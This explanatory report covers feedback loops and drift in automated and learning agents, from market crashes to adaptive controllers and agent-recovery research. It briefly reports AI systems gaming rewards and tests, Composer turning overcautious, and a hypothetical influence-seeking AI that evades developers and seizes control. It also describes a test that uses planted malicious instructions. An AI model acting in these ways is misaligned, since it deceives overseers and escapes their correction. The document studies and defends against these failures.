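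The program's direct effect on itself was weak. Each contract it sold added one to the trading volume, so it would sell an extra 0.09 contracts over the next minute, a loop gain of 0.09. If other traders resold that contract among themselves, the volume would rise further. The gain would reach 1 if each contract the program sold led to about 11 trades. It is hard to establish how many trades each sale caused, because many would have happened anyway. But volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so other traders' responses probably mattered more than the program's own sales.

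In effect, the program used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually suggests plenty of buyers, but that afternoon volume rose sharply while most buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen by 5.1%. Buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

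At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

By then the fall had spread to share prices, because some traders had bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Lower share prices then triggered investors' standing instructions to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse.

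### Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that mostly just repeated itself. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order penalizing the firm, traces the fault back almost a decade.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, the company moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. The new software reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

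When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server began running Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

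At Knight, each needless order had the same cause, and earlier orders did not make later ones more likely. A five-second pause seems to have helped break the loop in the Flash Crash, but at Knight it would only have delayed the next needless order.

Knight's staff then spread the fault while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg too. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.

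The mutual fund's program and Knight's software followed fixed rules that didn't change in response to results, so neither was a learning agent. The two cases are evidence that speed and connections can, as the SEC says, "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". They provide no evidence about how often learning makes an error grow.

### A learning agent that people corrected in time

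Cursor's coding agent Composer is a closer example because it learned from its sessions while people were using it. It began asking questions instead of making risky edits, but the harm stayed small because people had time to respond and could reverse the change.

Each new version took several hours, the falling rate of editing was easy to measure, and changing the reward was enough to correct the habit. Developers are less likely to catch a problem they don't measure. OpenAI had begun training another model before it found the cause of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, even though those mentions were easy to count.

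### The argument for catastrophe

Some researchers argue that failures of AI systems could become permanent and affect all of humanity. Two influential versions of the argument are by Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, and by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Together they suggest this chain of premises:

1. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI systems.
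2. Those systems, or the institutions that use them, increasingly pursue something other than what people want.
3. As people do less of the work, they lose the means to correct this.
4. Failures in one part of society cause or worsen failures in others.
5. Eventually people can't regain control.

Christiano argues that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, police could use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might do this by suppressing complaints. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complex, people would need other AI systems to correct the measures, and those would also learn to pursue something easy to measure.

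Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would perform well in training because that would win them wider use, and developers would struggle to tell them apart from systems that simply did their job. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then make a few automated systems fail. Those failures would change the conditions in which other systems work, and these would begin to fail too because the new conditions were unlike their training. In this report's terms, input drift would spread from one system to the next. This would differ from an ordinary accident because the influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people might be unable to remove them.

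Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending in the economy, and when their paper appeared, workers' share of national income had stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and have less influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

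Several of these changes could reinforce themselves. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on winning favourable laws, and then profit more. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. The economy could keep growing, so the usual measures of success might look excellent without revealing these changes.

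A catastrophe might not require amplification. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one in which smaller disruptions add up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a single event overwhelms it. Evidence that every loop has a gain below 1 would therefore not rule out a catastrophe.

AI systems now help to build their successors. If a flawed model writes the training tasks for the next model, it may pass on its flaw, and if it also writes the tests, they may miss that flaw. Even if each model were exactly as flawed as the last (a loop gain of 1), the harm could double with each generation if each one did twice as much work without additional checks.

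### Which premises have evidence

The McKinsey survey described earlier is good evidence that large organisations are using agents more, but it is less certain that competition will force them to give up control. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind, but too little control can also be expensive, as Knight found.

Researchers have repeatedly shown AI systems learning the wrong aim on a small scale, as with the customer service agent that gave refunds to earn high ratings. The evidence described so far gives much less support to the claim that AI systems will seek influence, because cheating on a test shows only that a model will exploit a score. Christiano considered influence-seeking very plausible but said he did not know how often training would produce it.

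The Flash Crash is good evidence that failures can spread between automated systems within a market. The spread from the economy to politics and culture is harder to measure, and Kulveit and colleagues support it mainly by reasoning about incentives. They also acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human labour. There is therefore no direct historical evidence on whether people would lose control of one.

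The claim that people could never recover has the least support. It is a forecast about systems more powerful and more widely used than any described here. In both market failures, the immediate problem ended within an hour.

The evidence on AI building its successors is mixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, note rapid progress on research tasks where success is easy to check. But in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected leading agents' papers. They plan to repeat these tests regularly with better models. Even an agent that can't do a whole research project can pass on an error if it contributes data, code or tests that people don't check well enough.

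### What could stop a growing failure

Many of the loops described earlier level off, and society may have similar limits. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out people's ability to reinterpret what is happening, organise and resist. A society that saw itself losing control would probably not carry on as before.

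This is an important objection, but it is too strong as a description of their paper, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss voting, strikes and boycotts, and argue that AI would weaken them. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform and thinks some countries might slow down, but predicts those countries would fall behind economically and militarily. The disagreement is over whether resistance would be stronger than the pressure to continue, which neither side has measured.

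Jedlička warns that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause sudden social conflict, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make its customers withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

Small failures can warn people before a large one happens, which is another reason for optimism. Composer's developers responded to such a warning. But Christiano points out that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see the medium-sized one that would persuade them to make expensive changes.

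People can also learn too little from a warning. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight ran a weekend drill with test data, accidentally kept using those data when real trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but, according to the SEC, didn't consider more broadly whether it could stop other kinds of mistaken orders.

Kapoor and colleagues argue for strengthening institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Slow steps like these leave time to find mistakes, but Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every delay and suggest looking for ways to make drug testing faster. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious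 reform. They consider alignment only one of many defences and call resilience the most neglected.

The market failures partly support this view. The exchange already had an automatic pause before the Flash Crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes probably do little harm to how well markets direct money to where it is useful. Knight bore its own $460 million loss, although its trades also gave some other investors worse prices. But a rule requiring brokers to control this kind of risk had applied since 2011, and Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012 despite the gaps in the firm's controls.

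Institutions can best contain a failure that starts in one company or market, because the people and organisations around it can still respond. They offer less protection against the gradual change Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the institutions themselves come to depend less on people.

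## Detecting drift and keeping corrections stable

People can stop a growing error only once they notice it, and a badly timed correction can make the error worse. Statisticians have studied how to detect change, and control engineers how to correct for it safely, since well before AI agents existed.

### How a drift detector works

Most drift detectors monitor either a model's inputs or its errors. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) lists five standard detectors and points out that they raise an alarm without explaining it, so it proposes a test that also identifies which inputs are involved. One of the simplest on its list is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It follows a model's error rate:

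1. After each task, the detector compares the result with the correct answer and updates p, the share of the n tasks so far that the model got wrong.
2. It calculates how much that share would typically vary by chance, s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. It remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest.
4. If p + s rises above the remembered p by more than twice the remembered s, it issues a warning and starts saving new examples.
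5. If the rise exceeds three times the remembered s, it reports drift. A new model then learns from the saved examples, and the count starts again.

Suppose an agent has failed 10% of its first 900 tasks. Then s is 1 percentage point, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 12% and the alarm at 13%. If the agent then starts failing 30% of its tasks, the warning comes after about 47 more tasks and the alarm after about 100. The alarm is slow because the 900 older results dilute the new ones. ADWIN, another detector on the list, reduces this delay by comparing older and newer data and dropping the older data when the two differ.

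### Late answers and moving baselines

DDM needs the correct answer to every task. If the answers arrive 500 tasks late, the alarm in this example comes after 600 tasks instead of 100, by which time the agent has failed about 180 tasks instead of 30.

Monitoring the inputs avoids the wait, but it can miss concept drift, such as the town's new speed limit. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) simulated drift with known causes and found that accuracy can fall even when the distribution of inputs hasn't changed.

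A worse problem arises when the agent's own actions shape the "correct" answers it is measured against. In the bread shop where demand is either 80 or 120 loaves, a detector could measure error as the gap between the agent's order and the till's recorded sales. The average gap falls from 10 loaves a day in the first month to 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. The detector would therefore show steady improvement, even though the agent's order equals average demand in the first month but is 10 loaves below it in the second and 15 below it in the third.

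Comparing an agent with its own past has a similar weakness. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a stability index for groups of language-model agents, using each group's first 20 interactions as the baseline. The index combines 12 measures, such as which tools the agents use and how often they agree, and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. It would count an agent that was wrong from the start as stable, and could count one that adapted correctly to a change as drifting. Because the index is a weighted average, it can also hide a serious problem. Rath calls the rate of human intervention the ultimate indicator of drift, but it makes up only a fifteenth of the index. If the score for that measure fell from perfect to zero and nothing else changed, an index of 0.94 would fall to about 0.87, which is still too high to signal drift.

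All the results in "Agent Drift" are simulated. Across 847 workflows, task success was 87.3% for stable groups and 50.6% for drifting ones, and the index fell faster over time. Reminding the agents of examples from their baseline period prevented 70% of the fall in the index. These figures depend on how Rath modelled the agents, so they are testable predictions and don't show that real agents drift this much or that the remedy works.

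### Who caused the drift?

Hospital readmissions may change because the population is ageing, which is Fybish and Susnjak's example of outside drift, or because the hospital acts on its own predictions. An ordinary drift detector raises the same alarm in both cases.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, proposed what they describe as the first method for detecting self-caused drift specifically. It replaces a model's predictions with a fixed pattern and checks whether the data respond. Suppose a lender suspects that approving certain loans attracts more applications of the same kind:

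1. The lender divides applicants into bands by one feature, such as income, and gives alternate bands the labels "approve" and "reject", whatever the model would have predicted.
2. After 1,000 applications the lender swaps the labels, and does so again after every further 1,000.
3. Within each block, the method compares the first 100 applications with the last 100 to see which kinds have become more common.
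4. For each class of applicant, such as people who would repay, a statistical test checks whether these changes differed between applicants who got the right label and those who got the wrong one.

A recession might also change who applies, but it wouldn't reverse every time the lender swapped the labels.

Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known self-caused drift, so they simulated it, running each test 50 times with 100,000 cases. The method did poorly when the feedback was weak and the blocks were short, but worked well otherwise. On real records of loans and water quality to which they had added feedback, it was nearly perfect at all but the weakest level of feedback. It failed completely on credit card fraud, because only 0.172% of the cases were fraudulent. When there was no self-caused drift, it still raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. The researchers consider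 that rate low, but they had set the statistical test to allow only 1%.

DDM missed the self-caused drift every time on the same problem, because the feedback had made the cases easier to classify and so the error rate fell. ADWIN did better than the new method at monitoring a model that caused drift, but it can't distinguish self-caused drift from outside drift.

The main drawback is that the lender has to make wrong decisions on purpose, which would be unacceptable in much of medicine. Letting the ordinary model handle some cases leads to fewer deliberate wrong decisions but weakens the test. With a model that itself caused drift, detection had already dropped when the model handled a quarter of the cases. The test also has to come early, because once people have fully adjusted to a model, their behaviour stops changing and there is no drift left to detect.

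The bread shop's owner could run a simple test by stocking 90 loaves one week and 110 the next while demand is steady at 120. Recorded sales would rise from 90 to 110 along with the stock, showing that stock was limiting sales.

Later work looks at how to cope with drift that a model itself causes. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that each retraining can cause new drift, and proposes a classifier that tolerates the drift instead. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats each round's data as a mixture, with a share α from outside sources and the rest a response to the current model. In the earlier bank example, this would multiply the loop gain by 1 − α. If 20% of the data came from outside, a gain of 1.1 would fall to 0.88, and the predictions would no longer diverge. But if the outside data keeps changing, the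 predictions have no fixed answer to settle on, so the paper drops convergence to a single model as its goal.

### Correcting too much or too late

Even a perfectly measured error can grow if the correction is too strong. Suppose that each round removes a fraction η of the current error:

e(t+1) = (1 − η)·e(t)

This is the loop-gain rule with a gain of 1 − η and no new error, so the correction converges for any η between 0 and 2. When η is 0.5, the error halves each round, and when η is 1, it disappears after one round. When η is 1.5, the correction overshoots but the error still shrinks, with 10 becoming −5 and then 2.5. When η is 2, the same error alternates between 10 and −10 forever, and above 2 the swings grow.

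Delay halves that range. If each correction acts on the error from one round earlier, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − η·e(t−1)

Starting from an error of 10, with no correction in the first round because no measurement has arrived yet, the errors are:

| η | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
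| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

When η is 1, the first correction removes the whole error in round 2. But the next correction responds to round 1, when the error was still 10, so it subtracts 10 again. To find the exact limit, suppose the error is multiplied by z every round. Then z² − z + η = 0, and the product of the two solutions is η. When η is above 0.25, the solutions are complex numbers of size √η, so the error swings back and forth, and the swings shrink only if η is below 1.

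Longer delays lower the limit further, to 0.62 when the error is two rounds old, 0.28 at five rounds and 0.15 at ten. Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours. If a bad edit took a day to detect, each correction would respond to a version about five rounds old, and correcting even a third of the error each time would cause growing swings.

Small corrections are safer, but they leave the agent behind when the world keeps changing. If demand for bread rose by 2 loaves every day and the agent removed a tenth of its error each day, its shortfall would level off at 20 loaves, where the daily correction equals the daily rise.

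### Controllers whose settings wander

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that studies controllers that adjust their own settings as they run. Researchers in this field found that such a controller can work well for a long time while its settings get steadily worse.

Suppose a controller keeps a hall 10 degrees warmer than the air outside. Each hour the hall loses 20% of that extra warmth, or 2 degrees, and the heater adds 1 degree for each unit of power, so 2 units hold the temperature steady. The controller has to learn both the rate of heat loss and the strength of the heater, but as long as nothing changes, it can learn only their ratio from its readings. Estimates of 4% and 0.2 degrees fit equally well, because the hall would then lose 0.4 degrees an hour and 2 units of power would replace them. Small measurement errors can therefore push both estimates far from the truth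 without affecting the temperature.

Then someone turns the thermostat up by 1 degree. The right response is 3 units of power for the next hour. With the wrong estimates, the controller calculates that it needs 7, and the hall ends up 4 degrees too warm. If both estimates have shrunk to a fraction r of their true values, the controller in effect corrects 1/r times the error each hour, which is 5 times the error in this example. The swings grow whenever this multiple is above 2, which happens when the estimates are below half their true values.

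These swings contain a lot of information, so the controller soon learns better estimates and the hall settles down. The readings then become uninformative, and the estimates can start to wander again. Engineers call these episodes *bursting*. An agent that has handled the same kind of request for months could have a similar problem, because a lesson that has become too general does no harm until an unusual request arrives.

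By the early 1980s, researchers had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed how much these proofs depended on assuming that engineers knew the machine's basic form and that nothing disturbed its measurements. In the paper's best-known example, the machine behaves almost like a simple, slow one but also has fast internal motions that the controller's design ignores. Stronger feedback would never make the machine unstable without these motions, but with them it becomes unstable once the feedback strength passes about 17.

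Small disturbances were enough to push the feedback that far. A simple adaptive controller designed to hold a machine at zero strengthens its feedback at a rate proportional to the square of the error. A square is never negative, so if a disturbance keeps the error from reaching zero, the feedback keeps getting stronger. Rohrs and colleagues found that this could happen with a regular disturbance of any frequency, including a constant offset, and with commands that oscillated at certain frequencies. They concluded that engineers couldn't confidently use any of the algorithms in the study.

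### Four safeguards and what they cost

A *dead zone* stops the controller from learning when the error is small enough to be noise. If the bread agent ignored any gap below 5 loaves, random variation would no longer move its estimate. But it would never correct a real shortage of 4 loaves, and a disturbance larger than the zone could still make the settings wander.

*Leakage* constantly pulls the settings back towards a starting value. Suppose that each day the bread agent corrects 20% of the gap between its estimate and true demand, but also moves 5% of the way back to its original estimate of 100. If demand is 120, the estimate settles at 116, where the two pulls balance, so the shop stays 4 loaves short even with perfect data. Leakage can also make a controller slowly lose good settings when little new information arrives to oppose the pull.

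Engineers can also bound the settings. In the heated hall, keeping both estimates above 60% of their true values would limit the correction to 1.67 times the error, and the swings would die out. Engineers need to know the true values approximately in advance, and if those values move outside the bounds, the controller's estimates can't match them.

The remaining safeguard is to keep the inputs informative. Raising and lowering the hall's temperature by half a degree now and then would let the controller distinguish heat loss from heater strength. The temperature would be slightly less steady, just as the bread shop would waste some loaves or turn away some customers when it varied its stock. None of the other three safeguards deliberately disturbs the system or gives the controller new evidence about what its settings should be.

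### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which determined how strongly the control surfaces responded to errors in the plane's motion. The controller weakened the response when it detected oscillations that might signal instability, and strengthened it otherwise. This kept the response as strong as possible, but also close to the point where the plane would become unstable. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two.

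On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, sparks from an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The plane slowly turned off its heading, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The plane came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down and in a dive. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds later the plane started to break up.

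Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on the controller. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight and represented the electrical fault as an assumed 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated plane drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive while the controller oscillated, much as in the real flight. Unlike the real plane, it never recovered from the spin. Dydek and colleagues concluded that the MH-96 couldn't handle such a sudden change. They then gave the simulated plane a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight. They claimed that this design would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe, but a simulation of one assumed failure is weak support for such a broad claim.

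Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the people and instruments involved. Ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good despite several signs of trouble, and they could very probably have saved it by ending the mission early. But the MH-96 was known to oscillate when its response was near maximum strength, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations destroyed the plane. Adams was supposed to turn the MH-96 off when he switched to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillations, but he apparently forgot.

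On this account, the controller didn't start the accident but did turn a dive into a breakup. Like the controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied later, the MH-96 had a weakness in that it kept strengthening its response as long as nothing seemed wrong. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving an adaptive flight controller. The crash didn't end interest in adaptive control, and NASA has since borrowed ideas from the MH-96 for its Space Launch System rocket, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

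### Testing and approving an agent's updates

The proofs from adaptive control don't apply to language-model agents, which have billions of weights and no simple equation for how they respond. But developers can use similar safeguards.

A fixed set of test tasks with known answers gives a baseline that the agent's actions can't change. Developers can catch gradual decline more reliably by comparing each new version with the original than with the previous version. Suppose the agent passes 90% of 400 test tasks, so its score typically varies by 1.5 percentage points through chance, and the developer rejects any update that lowers the score by more than 3 points. If each update lowers the agent's true accuracy by 1 point and the developer compares each version with the one before, almost every update will pass. Comparing each version with the original would usually stop the decline by about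 the fourth or fifth update.

A fixed test goes out of date when the right answers change, and an agent that has correctly adapted to a new rule will then fail it. Someone therefore has to update the test with data that doesn't come from the agent. If the new answers come from the agent's own successes, the test will again shift with the agent.

Developers can also require approval before an update takes effect. Lam and colleagues propose a check that rejects any new memory that contradicts a protected set of core facts. They haven't tested it, but expect it to slow the agent down and sometimes block genuine changes, such as a user's new address. It would also miss mistakes that don't contradict those facts, so the bread agent's faulty note to order extra bread on Saturdays would probably pass.

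A less obvious drawback of approval is delay. If the agent keeps proposing corrections while earlier ones wait for review, it may correct the same error twice, as in the table above. It would be safer to hold back further changes to the same instruction or estimate until the approved change has taken effect and its results are known.

### Protected records and smaller updates

Lam and colleagues also propose that agents keep an original log that they can add to but not alter. The system would periodically use this log to check and repair the agent's working memory. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates could reach T × ε. Repairing the memory every N updates limits the total to about N × ε, plus any error the repairs miss.

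This proof assumes that errors add up without compounding. Frequent repairs matter far more if the loop gain is above 1, because the error then grows faster the longer it goes unrepaired. The earlier puzzle experiment gives some support for keeping original records, since GPT-5.4 did best with its raw records alone. But a log can't correct records that were wrong from the start, such as the till's sales figures on sold-out days.

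Lam and colleagues suggest dealing with outdated memories by giving each one less weight the longer it has gone without a successful retrieval. This would clear out unused memories, but a wrong memory that the agent uses every day would always count as fresh.

Limiting the size of updates plays the same role as a small η, and some training methods already do this. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained small language models with a method that limits how much each update can gain by changing the probability of an output. The method also penalises the model for moving away from its original version, which is a form of leakage. The limit alone wouldn't prevent a long series of small changes in the same direction. If a habit became 1% more common with each update, it would be 2.7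 times as common after 100 updates. The penalty opposes such a series, but like other forms of leakage, it also opposes changes the agent needs.

### Going back and repairing the damage

El Hamraoui and colleagues built their small models to help an agent recover after it strays from its task. Another program must first identify where the drift may have started. The recovery model works backwards from that point, checking whether each of the agent's steps served the task, and stops when it finds several good steps in a row. If the agent only read information while off course, the system deletes that part of the agent's history and lets it continue from the earlier point. If the agent changed anything, for example by sending money or deleting a message, the system passes the case to a person.

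They tested this on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, music, payments and so on. They caused the drift by inserting a malicious instruction that sent the agent off to do a different task. In some tests the instruction appeared only once. In others it stayed in the environment, for instance in a mailbox the agent would read again, so the recovery model also had to write a warning. These are the completion rates, as percentages:

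| Agent and drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Recovery by a small trained model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instruction appears once | 35.3 | 0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o, instruction remains | 42.5 | 0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction remains | 20.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Recovery restored most of GPT-4o's performance but less of GPT-4o-mini's, because the weaker agent often failed to use the warning. In the first test, the same small model without the special training recovered nothing. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o's score without drift differed by 7 points between two sets of runs. The results also exclude tasks that the recovery model wrongly passed to a person, which may make recovery look more reliable than it was.

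The test was easier than most of the cases in the earlier sections because a planted instruction gives the drift a clear starting point, which may be missing when an agent gradually builds on its own mistake. The method also assumes that every step after the drift starts is off course. If an agent strays, happens to take several useful steps and strays again, the backward search could stop at the useful steps and leave the original mistake in place.

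Undoing what the agent has already done is harder, and the system doesn't do it yet. The recovery model only sorts the agent's changes into reversible and irreversible ones. Sorting was also the skill that improved least when the researchers trained the better of their two small models. Another model's rating of its sorting rose only from 0.72 to 0.78. The researchers plan to add a step that reverses changes automatically. An error in that step would be dangerous, because the system would be taking new actions based on its own wrong diagnosis.

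Correcting an agent that learns in use takes more than deleting part of its history. By the time someone notices the drift, the agent may have saved lessons from the bad period, and its developer may have used records from that period as training data. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory removes the saved lessons, but they can return, as the faulty shopping rule did, unless the developer also removes the bad records.
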